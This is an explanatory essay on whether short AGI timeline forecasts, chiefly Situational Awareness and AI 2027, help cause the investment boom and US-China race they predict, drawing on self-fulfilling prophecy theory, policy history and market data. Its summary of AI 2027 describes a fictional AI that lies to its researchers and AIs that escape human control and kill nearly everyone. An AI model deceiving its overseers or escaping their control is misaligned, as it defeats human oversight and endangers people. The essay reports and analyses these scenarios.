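# Do short AI timeline forecasts help cause the race and investment they predict?

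## How a forecast can change what it predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or a similar milestone, will arrive. Timelines differ by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed AGI forecasting for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Prediction markets and models that project from computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047, though for the harder target of machines that outperform humans at every task. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

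Critics say that short timelines, which put AGI only a few years off, help bring about what they predict. They hold forecasters partly responsible for the enormous spending on data centres and chips, and for the growing talk of a contest between the United States and China. Some defenders reply that forecasts only track progress that would happen anyway (the tracking view). Others reply that the forecasts are warnings, meant to prevent the outcome. The disagreement is over whether these forecasts are reflexive, meaning that publishing them changes the chance or the date of what they predict, and if so in which direction.

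### Two forecasts centred on 2027

Much of the argument concerns two documents. One is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, put online in June 2024. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant systems that could automate AI research. Aschenbrenner extrapolated from the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI language models that he compared to a preschooler and a smart high-school student. By his estimate, computing power was growing roughly threefold a year, algorithmic efficiency was improving at about the same rate, and turning chatbots into agents brought further gains. If those trends continued, another jump of the same size would come by 2027. He expected a race to build trillion-dollar computing clusters, and "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that the free world's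 survival would be at stake in a race with China. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), highlighted the line that superintelligence would be America's "most important national defense project".

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario dated 3 April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that does the work of the best human coder on AI research, only faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. By December, if the race continues, the company has one that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story splits into two endings when OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them and the news leaks. The company must either press on or go back to a less capable model. In the "race" ending, it presses on, and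 the AIs escape human control and kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it goes back, shuts the deceptive model down and builds safer ones.

The title has misled some readers. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, and that their medians, the years by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), had already put Kokotajlo's median at 2028 and the other authors' medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case. The authors also wrote that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything. In the same introduction they hoped to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". A forecaster can have both aims, but they conflict, because a forecast of disaster turns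 out wrong if it leads people to avoid the disaster.

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

Social scientists worked out much of the logic of such forecasts long before anyone applied it to AI. The sociologist Robert Merton named one kind in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He observed that predictions about Halley's comet do not alter its orbit, whereas predictions about people become part of the situation to which people respond. Under his definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy must start out as "a false definition of the situation", which then evokes behaviour that makes it true. His main example was a fictional bank in 1932 that is solvent until a rumour of insolvency spreads and depositors ruin it by rushing to withdraw their savings.

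In a shorter example from the same essay, which is closer to AI, two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps create one. By analogy, a timeline is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people believed and acted on it, and would not have come true otherwise.

Merton called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", a forecast that changes behaviour so much that the predicted event doesn't happen. It is now usually called a self-defeating forecast. For the general idea, he referred readers to his 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. An author who warns of an AI catastrophe presumably hopes the warning will help prevent it, and will look like a bad forecaster if it does.

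In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative forecast of the economy would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a forecast can change what people do and still come true. They distinguished private predictions, which influence nobody, from public ones, and asked under what conditions a public prediction could be correct.

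Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof that a forecast can be correct even after people react to it. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome after people react, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Since no outcome lies off the scale, R(P) − P cannot be negative when P is 0 or positive when P is 1. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the difference must be zero for some P on the scale, and a forecaster who publishes that value will be right.

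The theorem shows that such a forecast exists, but to find it the forecaster would need to know R. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this requires knowing how far people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Continuity is also doubtful for AI, because a government either launches a national AGI project or does not, and a slightly more alarming forecast could conceivably tip the decision.

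Some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. Others copy what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Palacio-Vera finds that when nearly everyone copies and everyone believes the forecast, a public forecast can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible. AI companies that spend because they expect their rivals to spend look more like the depositors than the drivers.

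### Moore's law and the RAND account

The best-known case in technology is Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as saying in 1996 that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since everyone in the industry knew that a firm that failed to keep that pace would fall behind. The Semiconductor Industry Association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and firms, investors and governments could plan around the same figures. Sarma and colleagues regard this as a benefit because a forecast can be a useful target for coordination.

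Moore's law differs somewhat from the self-fulfilling prophecy Merton described, because it began as an accurate observation and the chipmakers understood their own part in keeping it true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) reserves the term for cases where at least some of the people involved mistake the effect of their belief for an independent fact. It excludes conventions such as driving on the left, which drivers follow knowingly, and Moore's law seems closer to these.

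An AGI date is also a poorer target than a chip roadmap, because a company can't use it to decide what to build by next year. The trends behind the date are more like a roadmap. Aschenbrenner's trend of half an order of magnitude more computing power a year continues only while somebody pays for the chips. An investor who finances the next cluster because of that trend therefore helps to continue it.

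In their RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic AGI forecasts may speed up development by driving funding, attracting talent and signaling regulatory urgency, while pessimistic ones may slow it by reducing investment or inducing complacency. They add that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. These mechanisms are plausible, but Sarma and colleagues assert them without measuring them. Regulatory urgency could easily have the opposite effect, since alarmed regulators might slow companies down.

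### Speeding AGI up without being right

Some invented numbers make the possibilities easier to separate. They are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose that AGI would arrive in 2032 if nobody published a forecast. A forecaster then publishes the year F, and the arrival moves to

2032 − k(2032 − F)

where k is the strength with which the forecast pulls the event towards itself. For k between 0 and 1 this has the same form as a model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), in which the true probability of an event drifts part of the way towards the published one. With a forecast of 2027, four values of k give four different histories.

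| k | AGI arrives in | What the forecast did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2032 | Nothing (the tracking view) |
| 0.2 | 2031 | Brought AGI forward by a year, and was still wrong |
| 1 | 2027 | Fulfilled itself |
| −0.4 | 2034 | Defeated itself, by delaying AGI |

In the row for k = 0.2, which is the most often overlooked, the forecast misses by four years but still removes a year that people could have spent on making AI safe. A forecast can speed up AI development without coming true. Critics of short timelines therefore do not need to show that the forecasts are self-fulfilling, and a missed date does not prove that a forecast did no harm.

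In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, 2032 is the only forecast in this example that comes true after publication, unless k = 1, in which case any forecast would.

In real life, people see the forecast and eventually the arrival, but nobody observes the original date, when AGI would have arrived without the forecast. If the forecast is 2027 and AGI arrives in 2031, that fits k = 0.2 with an original date of 2032, but it fits k = 0 with 2031 and k = 0.5 with 2035 equally well. A correct forecast is no more informative, because AGI in 2027 could mean that the forecast caused it, or that AGI was due then anyway and the forecaster predicted it correctly.

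### What a causal claim needs

For Biggs, a prophecy is self-fulfilling if someone believes it, acts on the belief and thereby makes it true, and if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. For an AI timeline forecast to meet this definition, someone with power over money, policy or research must have read it or heard what was in it, believed it, and acted differently because of that belief. The action must also have changed the outcome.

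Evidence that decision-makers read a forecast is the easiest to find, but it is the weakest evidence that the forecast changed what they did. A politician who mentions a forecast in a speech may not believe it, and may have favoured the same policy for years. Biggs raises this doubt about one of Merton's cases, in which white Americans denied black children an adequate education, supposedly because they thought them less able. Biggs suspects that this belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear, in which case changing it would not have given the children better schooling. Similarly, an executive may cite an AGI date to justify a data centre that the company already wanted and would have built without the forecast.

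Forecasts might affect spending, racing and the arrival date differently. The effect on spending is the most direct, since an investor can act on a forecast within weeks. But a large rise in spending could move the arrival date only a little, because money buys computing power more readily than ideas, and Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed about half of AI progress to better algorithms. Racing could move the date in either direction, because a government that fears losing may invest heavily in its own companies but may also cut off its rival's supply of chips. Companies in a race might skimp on safety work even if AGI arrives no sooner. Evidence that a forecast raised investment therefore does not show that it brought AGI closer.

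When a forecast comes true, people can wrongly credit the forecaster's foresight or wrongly infer that the forecast caused the event. Merton described the first mistake, noting that the prophet of a false rumour will cite events as "proof that he was right from the very beginning". On the second, Biggs points out that in ordinary life beliefs often simply follow reality. Banks fail because they are insolvent, for example, and students do well because they are talented. In either case, an observer sees a forecast followed by the predicted event. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however strongly the predictions influence those outcomes. An observer who compares the two may therefore conclude that the forecaster is just very good. Perdomo's method also learns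 from many forecasts and outcomes, whereas AGI will arrive only once.

Progress in AI may be a common cause of both the forecasts and the spending. When a new model turns out much better than the last, forecasters shorten their timelines and investors buy more chips, and each group might have done so without hearing from the other. Existing enthusiasm for AI can also draw attention to a forecast. Fortune (2025), in a profile of Aschenbrenner, who by then ran a hedge fund, attributed his rise to investors already eager for AI, a Silicon Valley already enthralled by AGI, and politics that already framed AI as an arms race with China. On that account, these conditions contributed to his essay's fame at least as much as the essay contributed to them.

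It is hard to argue that "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" started the AI build-up, because by their own accounts the spending plans and short timelines were circulating before either appeared. Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" opens by reporting that, over the previous year, talk in San Francisco had moved from $10 billion computing clusters to $100 billion clusters to trillion-dollar ones. "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and colleagues, begins by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The two documents could still have enlarged the build-up, and the older belief in short timelines inside the companies could have helped to start it.

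## Did the forecasts feed a security race with China?

Critics of "Situational Awareness" have worried most about its effect on governments, because a country that treats AGI as a matter of national survival may build it faster and less carefully.

### The case against "Situational Awareness"

About six weeks after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, Gideon Futerman posted *Against Aschenbrenner* (GideonF, 2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum. Aschenbrenner had presented the race with China as a fact that serious people must face. Futerman called this narrative "performative" rather than descriptive, because he thought it made the dangerous world it described more likely.

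Futerman's first premise is securitisation theory, from international relations. It holds that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees. Measures that normal politics would rule out then become acceptable. Futerman imagines a coal plant whose pollution kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. But if a missile from the same country killed five people, the neighbour might bomb the launch site. The example shows that the number of deaths does not decide what counts as a security threat. However, a missile also reveals hostile intent, and more may follow, so rhetoric alone does not explain the difference. Charlie Harrison, commenting on the essay, suggested that military and economic incentives might do as much as rhetoric, or more, to turn AGI into a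 security issue.

The historical premise comes from Nathan Sears, whose 2023 doctoral thesis examined ten cases in which people tried to persuade the great powers that something threatened all of humanity. The cases include the control of atomic energy, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. By Futerman's account, the attempts failed when governments came to see the issue as a matter of national survival. In the 1940s, for example, governments feared losing a nuclear arms race more than the weapons themselves. The attempts on ozone, nuclear winter, biological weapons and nuclear proliferation at least partly succeeded.

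This pattern suggests that the national framing caused the failures, but it is hard to tell from ten cases. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had substitutes and no military value. Governments had reasons to compete over nuclear weapons whatever anyone said, because the weapons gave their armies an advantage. Biological weapons are a better test because they have military uses and governments still agreed to ban them in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed that ban and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

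Futerman's claims about what Aschenbrenner wrote are better supported. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Aschenbrenner used "existential" seven times, three of them about a race with China and only one clearly about the danger of AI to humanity. Stephen Clare, another commenter, replied that Aschenbrenner saw national security as a means of safeguarding humanity's future. Aschenbrenner had written that he feared dictators with superintelligence because he did not know what the right values were, and wanted a system in which different values could flourish. Futerman answered that the effect on governments would be the same whatever Aschenbrenner's motive, which seems right.

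The argument also depends on Aschenbrenner having influence. Futerman pointed out that scientists had shaped how governments saw nuclear winter and the ozone hole, and that the physicist Edward Teller had helped to spread false claims about Soviet capabilities during the "Star Wars" missile defence debates. He conceded that it was unclear how seriously anyone outside the AI safety community took Aschenbrenner. One commenter reported that "Situational Awareness" had moved them "pretty hardcore" towards national security as the most promising path, and that Futerman's essay had left them a little chastened. This is direct evidence of a changed belief, but it comes from one forum reader, not a policymaker.

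Finally, Futerman argues that the race could shorten the timeline. If AGI cost ten or a hundred times more than Aschenbrenner expected, only an enormous government project could pay for it, and a government would launch one only if it thought survival was at stake. Without that belief, AGI would take much longer. Futerman concludes that Aschenbrenner "essentially wants to burn up much of the existing timeline". This is a clear way a forecast could bring AGI forward, but the argument fails if private companies can raise the money themselves.

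### When talk of a race can start one

Aschenbrenner called his position "AGI realism". He thought governments would see the stakes for themselves once AI became powerful enough, so keeping quiet about the race would only leave America unprepared. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because he thought any government alarmed enough to sign one would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good, and because the treaty would be too easy to break. He also argued for racing on safety grounds, since America could spend an extra six months making sure its AI was safe if it led by one or two years, but not if it led by only one or two months.

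Clare thought Futerman had treated the matter as a choice between narratives and neglected these incentives. Futerman admitted he had missed the passage on treaties, but replied that states that mainly want security might still reach a stable agreement, and that Aschenbrenner's pessimism could be self-fulfilling.

Corin Katzke and Futerman developed this reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argued that the assumptions behind a race also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a reason to attack before that country finishes building it. A race would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. They therefore saw a trust dilemma, in which each government would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to.

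Some invented payoffs show why this matters for the forecasts. Suppose a government values the four possible outcomes as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 or 5 | 1 |

Let p be the probability the government assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average. If racing alone is worth 3, racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so the government should hold back whenever p is above one half. A forecaster who lowers p from 0.6 to 0.4 by convincing officials that China is probably racing will start a race. If racing alone is worth 5, racing is worth 1 + 4p, which is always more than 4p, so the government races whatever the forecaster leads it to believe about China.

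Futerman's argument depends on something like the 3, and Aschenbrenner's on something like the 5. But Aschenbrenner blamed the instability of treaties partly on "the fear that others will act on this incentive". That fear is a belief about what others will do, so talk of a race could matter somewhat even on his account.

A forecast can also change how much a government expects to gain from a race. A government that expects to lose control of its own superintelligence has less to gain from building one first. *AI 2027* contains warnings about China, which push towards a race, and warnings about uncontrollable AI, which push away from one.

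### AI 2027 and the vice president

Kokotajlo and his co-authors anticipated the charge that they were promoting a race. They wrote in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, "hoping to create a self-fulfilling-prophecy effect". They added, "We emphatically are not doing this", and said they hoped that what they depicted would not happen.

The footnote is good evidence of what they intended. SE Gyges, a critic of the scenario, objected that readers had instead taken it as a cautionary tale about competition with China, and thought the thriller plot had drowned out the message about safety. In both endings the Chinese AI is misaligned (it pursues goals its makers did not intend), and only an American AI turns out safe, so a reader who wants safe AI has reason to want America to win in the story.

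The best-documented powerful reader is Vice President JD Vance. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome in mid-May 2025 (Catholic World Report, 2025, *In new interview JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views*). Days earlier, Douthat had published a conversation with Kokotajlo. Vance said he had not heard it, but "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

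Gyges concluded from this that the scenario had completely failed to make the White House take a pause seriously. A reader of Gyges's critique disagreed, arguing that Washington had treated new technologies as contests with China for more than a decade, so it was a considerable achievement that a vice president who had read *AI 2027* did not dismiss a pause outright. Gyges replied that if officials have to choose between pausing and beating China, the pause loses "100 times out of 100".

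Vance's record suggests that his worry about China did not come from *AI 2027*. In February 2025, seven weeks before the scenario appeared, he told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". *Pope Leo XIV and JD Vance Open a New Chapter for American Catholics*, in the National Catholic Register, noted that he had repeatedly called for deregulating AI and had warned that less benign nations such as China would push ahead if America did not. His openness to a pause seems newer, but it is weak evidence that the scenario influenced him, because Douthat raised the idea. Vance also did not say that he would do anything differently.

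Both readings have some basis in the text. When the safety team asks OpenBrain to shelve its deceptive AI, the company's leaders hesitate for nearly the same reason as Vance. DeepCent is two months behind, and a pause could hand China the lead "and with it, control over the future", as Kokotajlo and colleagues put it. In the race ending, acting on this reasoning gets nearly everyone killed. In the slowdown ending, America slows down while China doesn't, and humanity survives, but the president first forces OpenBrain's American competitors to hand over most of their computing power. A reader could conclude either that America can safely slow down or that it must first build a commanding lead.

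Kokotajlo repeated the denial in Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, saying that such a future would be "actually quite bad for humanity". He also explained why governments would race, and his reasoning resembled Aschenbrenner's. If one country kept its superintelligence locked up while another used its own in factories and weapons, he expected the second to dominate completely after about a year, and perhaps to undermine nuclear deterrence. An official could use this explanation to argue for racing.

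Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they thought slowing down was a better choice than racing, though they did not endorse everything in the scenario's slowdown ending. When they answered their critics a few weeks later, they also welcomed the Trump administration's move to stop sales of the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, to China. They took this as a sign that the administration could accept good advice on AI. Restricting a rival's access to chips is a competitive measure, although it could also give America room to slow down.

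Many of those critics doubted that America would stay ahead, and the team responded with the post *Why America Wins*, which Scott Alexander described in *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*. A prediction of a secure lead ought to calm a government that fears losing. Max Harms, who otherwise liked the scenario, thought that China would not clearly fall behind and would not need to "wake up" to the race as it does in the story.

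### What came before the forecasts

The worry that talk of an AI race could cause one is older than either document. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric could make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners on safety, even if no race was under way. By then the rivalry had official backing. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and two months later Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

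The most important American measure, the export controls of 7 October 2022, also came before ChatGPT and 20 months before "Situational Awareness". The controls cut China off from the best AI chips and from much of the equipment for making them. The month before, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues recall that he predicted sweeping controls on AI chips in a scenario he wrote in August 2021. A blog post by a little-known researcher is unlikely to have caused American trade policy, so he seems simply to have foreseen the controls. These dates do not rule out influence from the older belief in short timelines, which some officials may have shared.

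The timing is more consistent with influence on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project, the commission's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The recommendation closely resembles Aschenbrenner's proposal, but the commission could have reached it independently, since it exists to warn Congress about China and the Manhattan Project is the obvious comparison for anyone who wants a crash programme. Without testimony from the commissioners or their staff, the order of events is not enough to establish that they took the idea from him.

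The administration also did not behave as if it believed in a race to AGI. The H20 ban that pleased Kokotajlo and his co-authors lasted about three months before officials reversed it in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. A government that expected AGI by 2027, and thought national survival depended on getting it first, would hardly sell its rival the means to build it. The vice president had read the forecast before both decisions.

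Evidence that China is racing to AGI is also mixed. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found plenty of competition over AI in general but little sign that the Chinese government was racing for superintelligence. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Douthat (2026), in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, that it was hard to call the contest a race because the US and China had such different goals.

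The case that the race is real starts with the stated aims of Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder said in 2023 that his company was aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said much the same in 2025 while announcing huge spending on data centres. If a state builds chip factories and power stations to spread AI through its economy, its leaders could later decide to use them to train an AGI, without telling anyone. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and Trump called it a "wake-up call". American officials could therefore see that they had a competitor without relying on forecasts.

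By November 2025, the contest over AI was "rapidly taking center stage" in America's rivalry with China, according to *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). Chivvis and Kahl also asked what beating China in AI would mean. The forecasters gave an unusually definite answer: the first country to reach AGI could win lasting military and economic dominance. The case for a Manhattan Project for AGI depends on that idea, though rivalry over chips and exports doesn't. The idea also had backers with more reach than the forecasters, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2024 proposed that democracies form an "entente" to secure the lead. The forecasts may have done more to change what officials thought their country could win than to start the competition.

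### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected that idea of the prize. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, less than two weeks after *AI 2027*, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies take decades to transform economies because companies have to reorganise their work and people have to learn what the new tools are good for. A country that invents a better model a few months early therefore gains little unless it also puts the model to use. This makes the payoff from racing alone much smaller in the table.

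In *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby, a writer on economics and technology, similarly concludes that the outcome of the race itself may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought fear of superintelligence could lead governments to make serious mistakes. Officials who expect one uncontrollable system may try to limit powerful AI to a few trusted groups. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, such restrictions would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to build defences. They instead recommended resilience, or strengthening society's protections against misuse and accidents regardless of who has the technology. They also wanted governments to fund research on risks and collect better evidence about how people use AI.

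Forecasters who expect fast progress reply that slow adoption would not hold back an AI company that was automating its own research. Anton Leicht had argued that companies must deploy AI widely and successfully to keep attracting investment. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that in their scenario most of the development happens behind closed doors within about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. The decisive events could then be over before most of the economy had adopted AI. Steve Newman objected that a single research step that AI cannot speed up would slow the whole process. Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed Ryan Greenblatt's argument that an AI better than the best researchers at everything would leave no such step for humans, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could still matter a great deal.

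In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with Kokotajlo and several of his colleagues, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that an explosion of AI progress inside a secretive company would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor still considered such an explosion unlikely, whereas Kokotajlo thought it could happen within a few years.

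## Did short timelines and safety warnings bring in the money?

Companies and their investors have paid for most of the AI build-up. Critics describe a loop in which the head of an AI company predicts AGI within a few years, investors pay for more computing power, the computing power produces better models, and the better models make the next prediction easier to believe. In October 2025, Goldman (2025) wrote in *As AI bubble warnings mount* that investors were now betting that AGI was "right around the corner" rather than just backing companies. The day before, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England had warned of trouble in the markets if investors' enthusiasm faded.

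Most of this loop is uncontroversial. More computing power helps produce better models, and better models lead people to shorten their timelines. People dispute whether predictions bring in money, because investors may instead be responding to products that work and sell.

### Forecasts beside spending

The table lists forecasts by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alongside the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which build many of the data centres that AI companies use. Capital spending is money put into lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips. The totals are rounded, and the 2026 figure is what the four companies planned to spend as of February 2026. Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human.

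| Year | Sam Altman | Dario Amodei | Demis Hassabis | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI beyond expert level in most fields within ten years | AI that talks like a well-educated person in two or three years | AGI in a few years, maybe within a decade | $150 billion |
| 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Powerful AI as early as 2026, or much later | AGI within a decade would be no surprise | $230 billion |
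| 2025 | AGI probably before January 2029 | Powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | AGI in five to ten years | $380 billion |
| 2026 | Early superintelligence perhaps a couple of years away | Powerful AI perhaps one or two years away | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | $650 billion |

All three men were already making bold predictions in 2023, but spending that year was about the same as in 2022, partly because Amazon was cutting back on warehouses. Spending then more than quadrupled in three years, while Hassabis's predicted date stayed in the early 2030s and Amodei's moved by only about a year. New forecasts therefore explain the timing of the spending poorly. When Aschenbrenner published his essays, he himself said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that ChatGPT had set off the acceleration, and he pointed to an earnings report a year earlier that had sent Nvidia's shares up 25%.

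Investors could still have come to believe an old forecast once the models made it look plausible. The best evidence comes from Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a bigger risk in building for superintelligence in five years if it turned out to be possible in three. His timeline directly affected Meta's budget, but he may have got it from his own researchers rather than from a published forecast.

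Anthropic's accounts support both explanations. In November 2026, shortly before going public, the company reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Customers were paying for work its models could already do, and Axios credited the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). But growth had slowed and the company was making an operating loss again (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It had also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

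That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic spread the payments evenly over ten years (a hypothetical schedule), it would pay about $90 billion a year on annual revenue of $68 billion. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing, but a company whose revenue had just grown twelvefold in a year could expect further growth without believing in AGI.

### How markets react to better models

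Markets offer a quicker test, because prices move within days of news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how the yields on US government bonds, the interest rates investors accept for lending to the government, responded to 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. These yields don't depend directly on any AI company's profits, so a reaction suggests that investors expect AI to change the whole economy.

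On average, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that coincided with a shift to an earlier median predicted date for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site. When the date moved later, the changes in yields were smaller and statistically insignificant.

The fall in yields is puzzling because, in simple models, faster AI progress should push them up. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi's basic model implies that investors came to expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Another explanation they consider is that AI enriches wealthy people who save most of their gains and buy bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes instead that growth from AI would make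 government debt safer, and estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion. A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

These events are product launches, which makes them weak evidence for the loop. A better model can move both the Metaculus date and the bond market without any bond trader looking at Metaculus (the common-cause problem). The bond-market effect is also small compared with the sums involved. If a company's borrowing costs also fell by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save $100 million a year on a $100 billion loan.

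At least one published scenario appears to have moved share prices. In February 2026, shares in companies such as DoorDash and American Express fell sharply after Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", in which AI puts large numbers of office workers out of work. New tariff threats were also worrying investors at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the scenario caused. Investors who sold these shares also did not necessarily put the money into data centres.

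Progress in AI sometimes drives money away from chips. After DeepSeek released its cheap reasoning model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. If anything, the release was a reason to expect AGI sooner, but investors worried that AI would need fewer chips.

### A forecaster with money on the forecast

Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that Aschenbrenner had launched alongside his essays, was one of the buyers during the DeepSeek panic. According to Goldman's 2025 profile of Aschenbrenner in Fortune, a major technology fund kept its shares after an analyst said "Leopold says it's fine". The story is second-hand, but it is a rare example of a forecaster's opinion changing what an investor did.

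Aschenbrenner's early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." He can therefore profit as soon as other investors share his forecast, even if AGI arrives late or never, which gives him a motive to spread it. But his spokesperson said he had almost all of his net worth in the fund, which suggests that he believes what he writes. A former colleague told Goldman that many people who agreed with his arguments still disapproved of raising money from AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified".

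The fund affects the build-up mostly indirectly. When it buys existing shares, the money goes to the sellers. The purchase helps a chipmaker build factories only if it raises the share price and so makes new capital cheaper. In October 2025 the fund managed about $1.5 billion, tiny next to that year's capital spending. But by July 2026 it had reached $45 billion, and others were copying it. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker article on the "Leopold trade", which meant investing in data-centre suppliers and betting against software companies.

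That month the fund nearly collapsed. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how traders worried about AI spending without clear returns pushed memory-chip shares down by about 30%. Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of capital. When banks demanded more collateral, he had to sell, which lowered prices further, and rivals who had worked out what he owned bet that he would have to sell more. He compared it to a bank run, which was also Merton's main example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. His famous forecast had not stopped investors from selling when they began to doubt the returns.

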